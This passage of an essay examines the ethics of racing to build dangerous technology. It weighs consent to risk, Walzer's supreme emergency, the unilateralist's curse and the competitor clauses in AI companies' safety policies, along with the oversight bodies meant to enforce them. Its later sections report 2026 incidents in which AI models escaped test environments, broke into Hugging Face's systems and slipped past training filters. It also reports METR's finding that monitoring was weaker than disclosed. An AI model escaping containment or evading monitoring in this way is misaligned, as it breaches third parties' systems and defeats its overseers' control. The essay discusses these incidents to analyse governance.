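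The most serious objection is that the threat could lead to war. Nuclear deterrence requires a country to retaliate after an attack, but MAIM requires it to strike first based on a forecast, possibly against a nuclear power. Rival leaders may not believe each other's threats, and if one of them is wrong, the result could be the kind of conflict the policy is supposed to prevent. Defenders can reply that covert sabotage carries less risk than bombing, and that even a modest chance of losing a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars should discourage people from starting it. That may deter a company's investors, but a government that expects the winner to dominate the world could accept much worse odds.

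Threatening to attack a rival's projects does not avoid negotiation for long either. The country making the threat has to say which projects it would attack, and the rival has to be able to show that its own projects are not among them. The two countries would then be discussing what to prohibit and how to inspect for it, with limits enforced by the threat of attack instead of a treaty.

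## Moral limits on taking risks with other people's lives

Even if every attempt at an agreement fails and a government's honest calculation favours going ahead with a dangerous technology, the argument from competition still needs premise 5, that nothing else forbids the act. Utilitarians readily accept this premise, but many other people think an act can have the best expected outcome and still be wrong. Just war theory, the traditional account of the ethics of war, takes this view. According to Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity*, the theory can condemn a war with the best overall outcome if the war lacks a just cause, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide.

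George the chemist worried about his own complicity and integrity. Premise 5 also depends on what a developer owes to the people it endangers.

### People who never agreed

Unlike volunteers in a vaccine trial, people who live near a laboratory that stores the virus have not agreed to the risk, and neither have people on other continents whom a pandemic would reach within weeks. AI raises the same problem on a larger scale. Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, so they have no say in what either government does, and very few of them own shares in an AI company.

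An elected government has some authority to take risks on its citizens' behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war treats fighting without this authority as a further wrong, on top of the harm the war does. But American voters cannot authorise risks to Kenyans, and nobody has authorised a private company to endanger the public.

We can't require actual consent from everyone a risky project affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that any resident of a town could then veto anyone else's driving there. Defenders of risky projects can appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if asked. If a rival's version of a technology would be more dangerous than ours, our going ahead might lower everyone's total risk of death, which would give each person a reason to agree.

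This argument is serious, but it is weaker for people outside the competing countries. Suppose that racing raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point and lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by ten. An American official might think that worthwhile. A Kenyan who expects to live about equally well under American or Chinese leadership would face a higher risk of death for very little benefit.

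### When people may endanger each other

Comparing expected values, as the break-even formula for racing does, is one way to decide whether a risk is permissible, but it ignores how the risk is distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so someone who minimises expected deaths must impose the 90% risk on one person. Minimising expected deaths also rules out special caution about large disasters, since it requires preferring a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths to a 1 in 1,000 chance of one.

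Whether a risk seems justified also depends on the values of whoever is weighing it. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* criticises thinkers who play down human extinction on the grounds that intelligent machines might carry on without us. The people who would die have good reason to reject a calculation that counts this outcome as a partial success.

Another approach starts from each person's right not to be harmed. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive a car, but if only chances above some limit count, we need a reason for choosing that limit. Nozick doubted that a tradition in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights could supply one. So people who believe in such a right have to allow exceptions, which they usually base on the size of the risk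 and the benefit. That brings back some of the weighing they wanted to avoid. But whoever creates the risk still has to justify it, and a one in a hundred chance of killing everybody needs a much stronger justification than driving a car does.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the risk belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, I may expose you to the risk of my driving because you may expose me to the risk of yours, and we are both better off in a society with cars.

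The United States and China endanger each other when they race, but this exchange of risks isn't fair just because it is mutual. If both would be better off holding back, the exchange benefits neither. People in other countries also bear the risk, though they neither can nor want to impose a similar one. A developer could make the exchange fairer by sharing the medical and economic benefits widely and giving outsiders some say over the rules, but it could not compensate anyone for extinction.

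### Supreme emergency

Some people accept these limits in normal times but would suspend them against a terrible enough enemy. The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended a version of this view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that soldiers may not deliberately attack civilians except in what Winston Churchill called a "supreme emergency". Bellamy sets out the conditions in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004). The danger must be imminent, so a fear about the future is not enough. It must also be "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as large-scale massacre, and there must be no other means of fighting and winning.

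Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities. He thinks it was justified from 1940, when a Nazi victory seemed close and Britain had few other ways to strike back, until 1942, when the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany had begun to suffer defeats. He thinks the decision was a moral tragedy even in 1940. He condemns the later bombing of German cities and the destruction of Japanese cities.

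Critics think this exception is too generous. Bellamy objects that it conflicts with Walzer's own belief in individual rights, and that Britain had help from the Commonwealth and could have attacked military targets instead. Walzer admits that he simplified the history. Primoratz calls Walzer's view vague and proposes a much less permissive standard, under which deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong". *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends Walzer, partly by arguing that the exception is very narrow. Even the exception's defenders, then, do not think ordinary rivalry would qualify.

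A laboratory that risks an accident does not intend to kill anyone, so Walzer's conditions may be too strict for research. But they do apply when someone claims that an emergency has suspended the normal rules. Walzer sets a less demanding standard for unintended deaths, but he still expects soldiers to accept some danger in order to spare civilians. By the same reasoning, a developer should accept losing some ground to its rivals to protect bystanders.

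The American atomic bomb project of 1942 comes close to meeting Walzer's conditions. The prospect of Hitler alone having atomic bombs was as horrifying as any in history. No treaty with Germany was possible during the war. The Allies sabotaged the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for German reactors, but they couldn't be sure that this would be enough. Imminence is harder to establish, since Compton had no intelligence behind his warning of German bombs. But a bomb takes years to build, and a country that waited for proof of an imminent attack would have started too late. It seems reasonable to relax the condition for a weapon of this kind, as long as the government keeps looking for evidence and stops using the emergency as a justification if the evidence points against it. By the end of 1944 the evidence did point against it, and under Walzer's doctrine Rotblat was right to leave Los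 Alamos.

Suppose an AI company's competitor is about to release a better model, and the company could keep up by skipping a two-month safety test. If it runs the test, it may lose a third of its customers. That danger is imminent, but it is not nearly horrifying enough to meet Walzer's standard. He excludes even most wars because they are about relative gains, and market share is by definition a relative gain. The company could also cut its prices, raise more money or ask the government to require the same test of everyone. Bankruptcy would be worse for its staff and investors, but they would survive it.

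A company might defend skipping a safety test to keep its customers by arguing that its decline would leave AI to reckless competitors, who would endanger everyone. This argument depends on the danger to the public, so the company has to show that losing those customers would make a catastrophe substantially more likely. An executive who believes the argument should also be willing to skip the test if doing so earned the company nothing.

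In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron considers whether our enemies could also invoke a supreme emergency, which is a useful check on governments. If the United States may take extreme risks because Chinese superintelligence would threaten everything Americans value, then China, which has heard American officials promise global dominance, can make the same argument. The United States could answer that its values are better, but it would then be relying on premise 2 rather than the emergency.

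### How much risk a threat can license

Most real threats are less extreme than Hitler with an atomic bomb, and the ethics of self-defence offers a more flexible standard for judging them. According to Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), philosophers generally agree that someone acting in self-defence must face an unjustified threat, have some grounds for preferring their own interests to the attacker's, and use force that is proportionate and necessary. Bystanders to a technology race have attacked nobody, so the case for putting them in danger has to be stronger than the case for harming an attacker.

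In the invented example below, a rival's programme creates a 10% chance of a global catastrophe. Our government can reduce that danger by being first or by preparing defences, but its own work adds some danger too. (The totals are simple sums, which is close enough for small risks.)

| Policy | Danger left from the rival | Danger we add | Total | Total if the danger we add counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
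| Do nothing | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Defensive research only | 9.2% | 0.1% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Slow programme | 7% | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| Crash programme | 6% | 3% | 9% | 12% |

Proportionality limits how much danger we may add. The crash programme reduces the danger from the rival by four percentage points, and that reduction could never justify adding more than four. The programme adds three, which is acceptable if we care only about the total. But many people think endangering someone is worse than failing to protect them. If it is twice as bad, the limit falls to two points and the crash programme becomes worse than doing nothing. Nobody knows the right multiple, but anyone who thinks it is above one has to hold a risky programme to a higher standard than expected value alone.

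The crash programme also fails the test of necessity, because the slow programme leaves less danger overall and adds less of it. Defensive research is a harder case, because it adds almost no danger but protects people less well than the slow programme. We then have to ask, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for war, whether the harm we avoid causing is large enough that we must accept a smaller chance of stopping the threat. The slow programme is still slightly better if we count the danger we add double, but if we count it four times, defensive research is better, with a weighted danger of 9.6% against 11%.

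The same entry argues that governments almost always overestimate how well force will work and overlook its unintended consequences, so the law should be stricter than moral principle alone would require. A government planning a crash programme could easily make both mistakes, so it is sensible to assume that the programme will remove less danger than its supporters expect and add more.

Regulators also set limits on total risk. According to Saeri and colleagues, many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would probably require action to reduce it. Their experts put the risk from competitive dynamics above that level. Even when the experts assumed that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Every company could say that its own share of the danger is well under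 the limit even when the total exceeds it, just as each of Glover's bandits could say that he took only a single bean from each victim.

### The unilateralist's curse

Mistakes in estimating risk are more dangerous when several people can each act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Even if everyone means well, whether the discovery gets out depends on the member who is most optimistic about sharing it.

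Suppose that an action's true value is −1, so it does harm, and that each person's estimate of the value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Someone will wrongly think the action good if the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If *N* people make independent estimates and any of them can act, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

For five people, that is about 58%. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

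The curse can arise without selfishness or rivalry, but rivalry can make it worse. If five laboratories consider a dangerous experiment and one underestimates the danger and starts, the other four can justify proceeding too, on the grounds that a rival will proceed whatever they do. Laboratories read the same papers and hire from each other, so their errors are not independent, and the true figure is probably lower than 58%. If all five made exactly the same error, it would be 16% again.

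Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They suggest several ways to do this, including sharing evidence and reasoning, though that may be unwise when the evidence is itself dangerous. People can also set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. An action may look good to someone only because that person is the most mistaken member of the group, so each member should act only if it looks *very* good. Under the paper's assumptions, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1. This reduces the chance that one of them carries out the harmful action from about 50% to 9%.

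People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or, if a vote is impractical, imagine how one would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists could meet at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety guidelines. National laws help less when the technology crosses borders, because whichever country views it most favourably will allow it.

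Deferring to the group can also block good actions. The table uses the same size of error and compares the harmful action with a mildly good one worth +0.5.

| Who decides | Chance the harmful action goes ahead | Chance the good action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 69% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 99.7% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 83% |

Voting prevents most of the harm but stops the good action about one time in six. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that we may remember the successes of people like Ellsberg better than the failures, such as Thomas Austin's release of a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, who might well have supported Ellsberg.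 If everyone else is already too timid, a few people acting alone may bring the group closer to the right amount of risk.

Blocking a good project one time in six seems acceptable when the technology could kill millions, especially since supporters can usually try again later, while nobody can reverse the release of a virus.

### When the judge stands to gain

Bostrom and colleagues assume that people's errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. This is generous to people who cite rivals to justify going ahead, because they usually gain if their argument succeeds. A general gets a bigger budget, a scientist gets to do fascinating work, and an AI executive may become very rich. They need not be lying, since most of us find an argument more convincing when we want it to be true.

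Suppose that self-interest raises all five estimates by 0.5. The chance that at least one of the five carries out the harmful action rises from 58% to 84%. The chance that a majority votes for it rises from 3% to 17%, because voting cancels random errors but not a bias that all the voters share. The vote therefore has to include people who don't stand to gain. This is a practical reason for including everyone affected, in addition to the moral reason that Bostrom and colleagues mention.

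In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, a critic of Anthropic argued that money makes the company's staff the hardest people to convince that their work is wrong. The same worry applies to Carlsmith's shares. This is a good reason not to let a company be the only judge of whether its rivals leave it no choice. It does not show that the staff are mistaken, and critics can have a stake in their own opinions too.

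One participant suggested imagining how the public would react if it fully understood what a company was doing. They expected worldwide riots over work with a double-digit chance of killing everyone, even if the company explained that others had already put everyone at risk. Another pointed out that nuclear weapons had not led to worldwide riots against their makers. Riots are a poor measure of whether something is wrong, but a company that would be afraid to explain its reasoning to the people it endangers should probably doubt that they would consent.

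### The dispute over doomsday machines

Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about whether any forecast could justify building technology that might cause human extinction. Samin, who began the thread, thought ordinary professional ethics forbids a company from releasing ever more powerful systems when its chief executive thinks there is a double-digit chance they will kill everyone. Another participant replied that someone at Anthropic might expect a 15% chance of disaster if Anthropic builds AGI first and a 30% chance if another company does. Someone answered that this comparison works only if Anthropic's success stops other companies from building AGI. If a second company later builds its own system, with a separate 30% risk, the total chance of disaster is 1 − 0.85 × 0.7, or about 40%. Anthropic would have to lower the second company's risk to below about 18% to bring the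 total under 30%. Its defenders hope it could do so through better regulation and safety research.

Two other participants, Ben and Neel, argued about the principle. Ben thought building an extinction machine is simply wrong, as murder is, whatever other people plan to do. In his view, if several people intend to kill Bob, you still may not try to kill him yourself, even if your attempt is slightly less likely to work than theirs. Ben agreed that consequences are what ultimately matter, but thought people predict them so badly that they do better by following firm rules, especially when the stakes are high.

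Neel thought an action that creates some risk of extinction could be permissible if it lowers the total risk. A murder victim would have lived if nobody had killed him, but if one company stops building AI, another may kill everyone anyway. Neel pointed out that common-sense morality has exceptions, such as for soldiers who fought the Nazis, and compared the AI case to performing a dangerous operation on a dying patient. Ben replied that surgeons need the patient's consent.

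Ben conceded that a company might be "only morally murky" if it loudly told the public that it was building a possible doomsday machine and campaigned for the government to shut the whole industry down. Neel took this to mean that they agreed in principle and differed only over how good the reasons had to be. A third participant thought Neel had missed the point, because such a warning is more like asking for consent than having a better forecast.

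Neel is right that an absolute rule is hard to defend if breaking it would save lives, and Ben never showed that it couldn't. But the comparison with surgery supports Ben's position more than Neel's. Surgeons may operate without consent in an emergency if the patient is unconscious and nobody can speak for them. A company that believes its work might kill everyone can still seek the public's consent by asking legislatures to decide whether it should continue.

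## How AI companies write competitors into their safety rules

Legislatures have mostly let AI companies decide when to stop, and each company decides under a safety policy that it wrote and can rewrite. Several of these policies contain competitor clauses, which make a company's duties depend on what its rivals do. These clauses turn the argument from competition into a written rule, so outsiders can see how much a company must establish about its rivals before it goes ahead.

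### What Anthropic used to promise

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, it would have stricter safeguards in place before going further. Version 2.2 (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote in the 2024 and 2025 versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate.

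Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026. The policy now separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. The policy treats AI safety as a collective action problem. It argues that the total danger from AI depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but gave up the promise because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

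In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three practical reasons for it. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, since the research organisation RAND has described its highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but thought it more honest to change the policy openly.

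The last of these reasons does not by itself justify going ahead. A company that cannot make a model safe alone has good reason to ask governments for help, but equally good reason not to build the model, and the old policy would have required it to stop. To justify building the model anyway, the company needs the argument from competition.

The same post contains some evidence that rivals respond to one company's example. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and OpenAI later acknowledged in a footnote that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Writing a report is a much smaller commitment than pausing for a year, so we can't infer that either company would have joined a pause, but the evidence is a reason not to treat their conduct as fixed.

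### The three scenarios

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. In Appendix A, Anthropic makes promises for three scenarios, two of which involve "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly caused by automated research.

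| Scenario | Trigger | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
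| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and would cost it no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first promise resembles Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead for safety work, except that it lapses once the lead is gone. The second is a form of mutual restraint, and suits a company that sees the race as a stag hunt. Neither promise to delay applies in what may well be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. The second scenario requires evidence about *every* relevant competitor, so a single reckless one is enough to release Anthropic from that promise.

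Anthropic is also released from its commitment when it is unsure whether a scenario applies. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and says it will use its best judgment. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover, and it revised the policy in April to make clearer that it is free to do so. This answers anyone who thinks the policy obliges Anthropic to keep going, but Anthropic has not promised to pause in those cases.

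### OpenAI's four conditions and Google's change of mind

OpenAI had a competitor clause before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests for abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of threat, also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified the safeguards.

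If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, gives four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the danger from rivals has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
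- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI keeps its full safeguards until it has evidence against a rival. Anthropic's promises to delay begin only when it has evidence about its rivals, so it has not promised to delay when it is uncertain. OpenAI also requires that the dangerous release has already happened, whereas Anthropic acted because it expected something similar to happen. As written, OpenAI's clause therefore requires more proof of premise 1.

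But OpenAI's framework also lets rivals affect its decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". This provision doesn't require OpenAI to announce anything, so a reckless rival might lower the standard in an ordinary review without OpenAI ever invoking the clause. The wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

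Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer about competitors. In the 2025 text, the company argued that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole field adopts them, and said that whether it adopts the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It did not say how many others would have to do so, or what it would do if only some did.

Google's best-known retreat concerned weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that list of forbidden uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. This is premise 2, but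 the argument is incomplete. A democracy can lead in AI without every AI company in it working on weapons, and American defence contractors were already working on them. Google would also have needed to argue that its refusal was depriving democracies of something they could not get elsewhere.

### A rival releases a dangerous model

Suppose a company releases a model that can do all the work of an AI laboratory's researchers and gives it hardly any safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a similar model nearly ready and cannot yet show that it is safe. Such a model would be "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy and "Critical" under OpenAI's.

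Nothing in Anthropic's appendix would require it to delay, because it would not be in the lead and not all its competitors would be careful. It would still have to carry out the plans that don't depend on what rivals do, such as keeping central logs of all critical development work and systematically assessing its models' alignment. If it justified going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it would also have to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, how that affected its judgment, the benefits of continuing, and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

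OpenAI would start with a promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met its Critical standard. It could lower that standard if it confirmed what the rival had done and the other three conditions held. Google DeepMind could cite the rival as a reason not to adopt some of its own measures.

All three companies would judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what other companies' models already pose. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can use a rival's model to learn how to make a pathogen, a refusal from Claude inconveniences legitimate researchers and sends the would-be attacker to the rival. Even here, two companies that both offer such a model can each cite the other's to justify offering their own.

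Marginal risk is a much weaker justification when the danger is losing control of the AI. One company's runaway system does not make another's safer, so each new system adds to the danger. Yet OpenAI's clause covers self-improving AI as well as biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's most important promises about competitors concern models that could automate AI research.

If every company reasons this way, the standard can fall a little at a time. Suppose the rival's model creates a 5% risk of catastrophe, and every other developer thinks that adding a tenth to the existing risk is not a "meaningful" increase. The first to follow raises the total to 5.5%, and the second raises it to about 6.1%. Each developer adds much less risk than the rival did, so each can say it is more careful than the rival. But after ten such decisions the total is 13%, an increase that all ten would have considered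 meaningful if it had happened in one step.

OpenAI's fourth condition prevents a company from sinking to the level of its worst competitor, and if that competitor improves, OpenAI has to stay ahead of it. A limit on total risk would stop the gradual slide. A limit of 6% would allow the first increase and forbid the second. Neither company's policy contains such a number, perhaps because nobody can measure these risks precisely, and perhaps because a company could exceed the limit through no fault of its own.

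### What the companies and their critics say

The best defence of competitor clauses is that they let a company be honest about what it would do. If a company would not stop while its rivals carried on, a promise to stop misleads regulators and the public, who may decide that no law is needed. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models, which gives outsiders information they can act on.

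*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly supports this view. GovAI thinks it better to admit constraints than to "keep commitments that won't be followed in practice". But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable, and it notes that Anthropic's new reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

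A company that is honest about its conduct can rebut a charge of deception, but not the charge that the conduct is too dangerous. If a builder leaves out fire doors because competitors do, admitting it doesn't make the building safer.

OpenAI's framework drew a similar complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by an outside critic, found the framework clearer and better organised than the previous version, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked. The competitor clause has the same weakness, since OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

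Amodei's more ambitious defence, the "Race to the Top", is that a careful company at the frontier can improve its rivals. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, Amodei says, those companies usually take much more interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

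Mowshowitz (2026) uses that concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to argue that by racing to stay ahead, Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If even its best practices are inadequate, as he believes, this is a bad trade. A company can also set an example from second place, so Anthropic might get much of the benefit with less acceleration. Amodei's recruiting story is believable for practices that attract good staff and require little sacrifice, but less so for a long pause, which would require rivals to give up the lead they are competing for.

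### Who can refuse inside a company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, normally make the final decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. But if a comparison with competitors "plays a major role" in the decision, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report.

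This rule is sensible because it requires more people to agree when the temptation to excuse oneself is greatest. But someone has to decide whether the comparison played a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy. An executive who wanted to avoid the extra vote could present the competitor as one consideration among many. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, without needing its consent.

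Anthropic's employees are a further check. At least 200 of them receive the complete risk report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Until July, everyone with ordinary clearance received the complete report. Anthropic says it restricted access because some of the information had become too sensitive to share that widely in a company of its size.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend against releasing a model, but the company's leaders may reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

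Everyone on these bodies is employed or appointed by the company, or belongs to its own control structure. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its directors also had to answer to a much wider group of investors. The bodies won't necessarily approve whatever management wants, but these ties are a reason to want someone outside the company who can object.

### Who can refuse from outside

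Anthropic's policy requires a full review by an outside expert only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, though the trust can ask for one at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they publish their findings. They have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes they will finish before the board and the trust vote but does not yet promise this, so their objections could arrive after the company has decided.

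In October 2026, METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

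If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, that protection weakens each time Anthropic makes them more capable. METR's finding is therefore a stronger reason for caution about the next model than about the ones it reviewed. But METR could only publish its opinion, not delay anything.

The same is true of embedded evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with some, and with an employee's access they should notice problems much earlier than someone who reads a finished report. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December. These auditors may have more formal standing, but an auditor checks a company against its rules. If those rules allow the company to go ahead because a rival has, the auditor will find nothing wrong. Anthropic's annual outside review has this limitation by design, since it covers whether the company followed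 its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

So far, no outsiders except government officials have made a leading American company hold back a model against its wishes. This year, for example, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models.

### Companies that stopped alone

OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. In July it disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the break-in. It said it would slow Astra's development, as its framework required. Axios first reported the news in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

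Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and much of the other work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

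The framework worked in one important respect. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt development at the Critical threshold, and it stopped a good deal of work when it thought it might have reached that point. Its account of the pause does not rely on what competitors were doing. But some work continued, and OpenAI itself decided which work met the new standard and could resume. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and set out the safeguards for releasing it.

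The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filters of a restricted training environment, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use. A safety case has to address the danger of the system itself, so arguing that competitors are worse would be a poor way to make one.

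Competitors did not immediately follow. The day after the August announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered such a pause unnecessary because its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. But by then Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

In late November Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially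 after a weekend of rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking, but investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would ruin the company.

So a leading AI company can stop some of its work for weeks, at considerable cost, while its rivals carry on. Neither company has tried stopping for a year, so it is unclear whether one could. Anthropic's plans suggest that it would wait longer if other developers had to wait too. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

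## How review bodies judge dangerous biological research

A biologist who wants to work on a dangerous pathogen usually needs permission from a review body, whereas an AI company mostly decides for itself whether to proceed. A review body is a committee or agency that can approve, change, delay or refuse research. The biologist might tell it that a foreign laboratory is about to do the same experiment. The body's rules determine whether it may count that as a reason to approve, but few of the people who wrote those rules seem to have considered the question.

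### What an ordinary ethics board may weigh

In the United States, most research on human beings needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people being studied. Under a federal rule, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board compares the risks to those people with the expected benefits, including the importance of the knowledge. Under the same rule, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks.

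This limit stops a board from blocking a sound study of drug use because its members dislike the laws that might follow. But it also stops the board from considering misuse. If scientists want to infect volunteers with a mild flu virus, the board can ask whether the volunteers might become seriously ill, but it can't reject the study on the grounds that a terrorist might one day use the findings.

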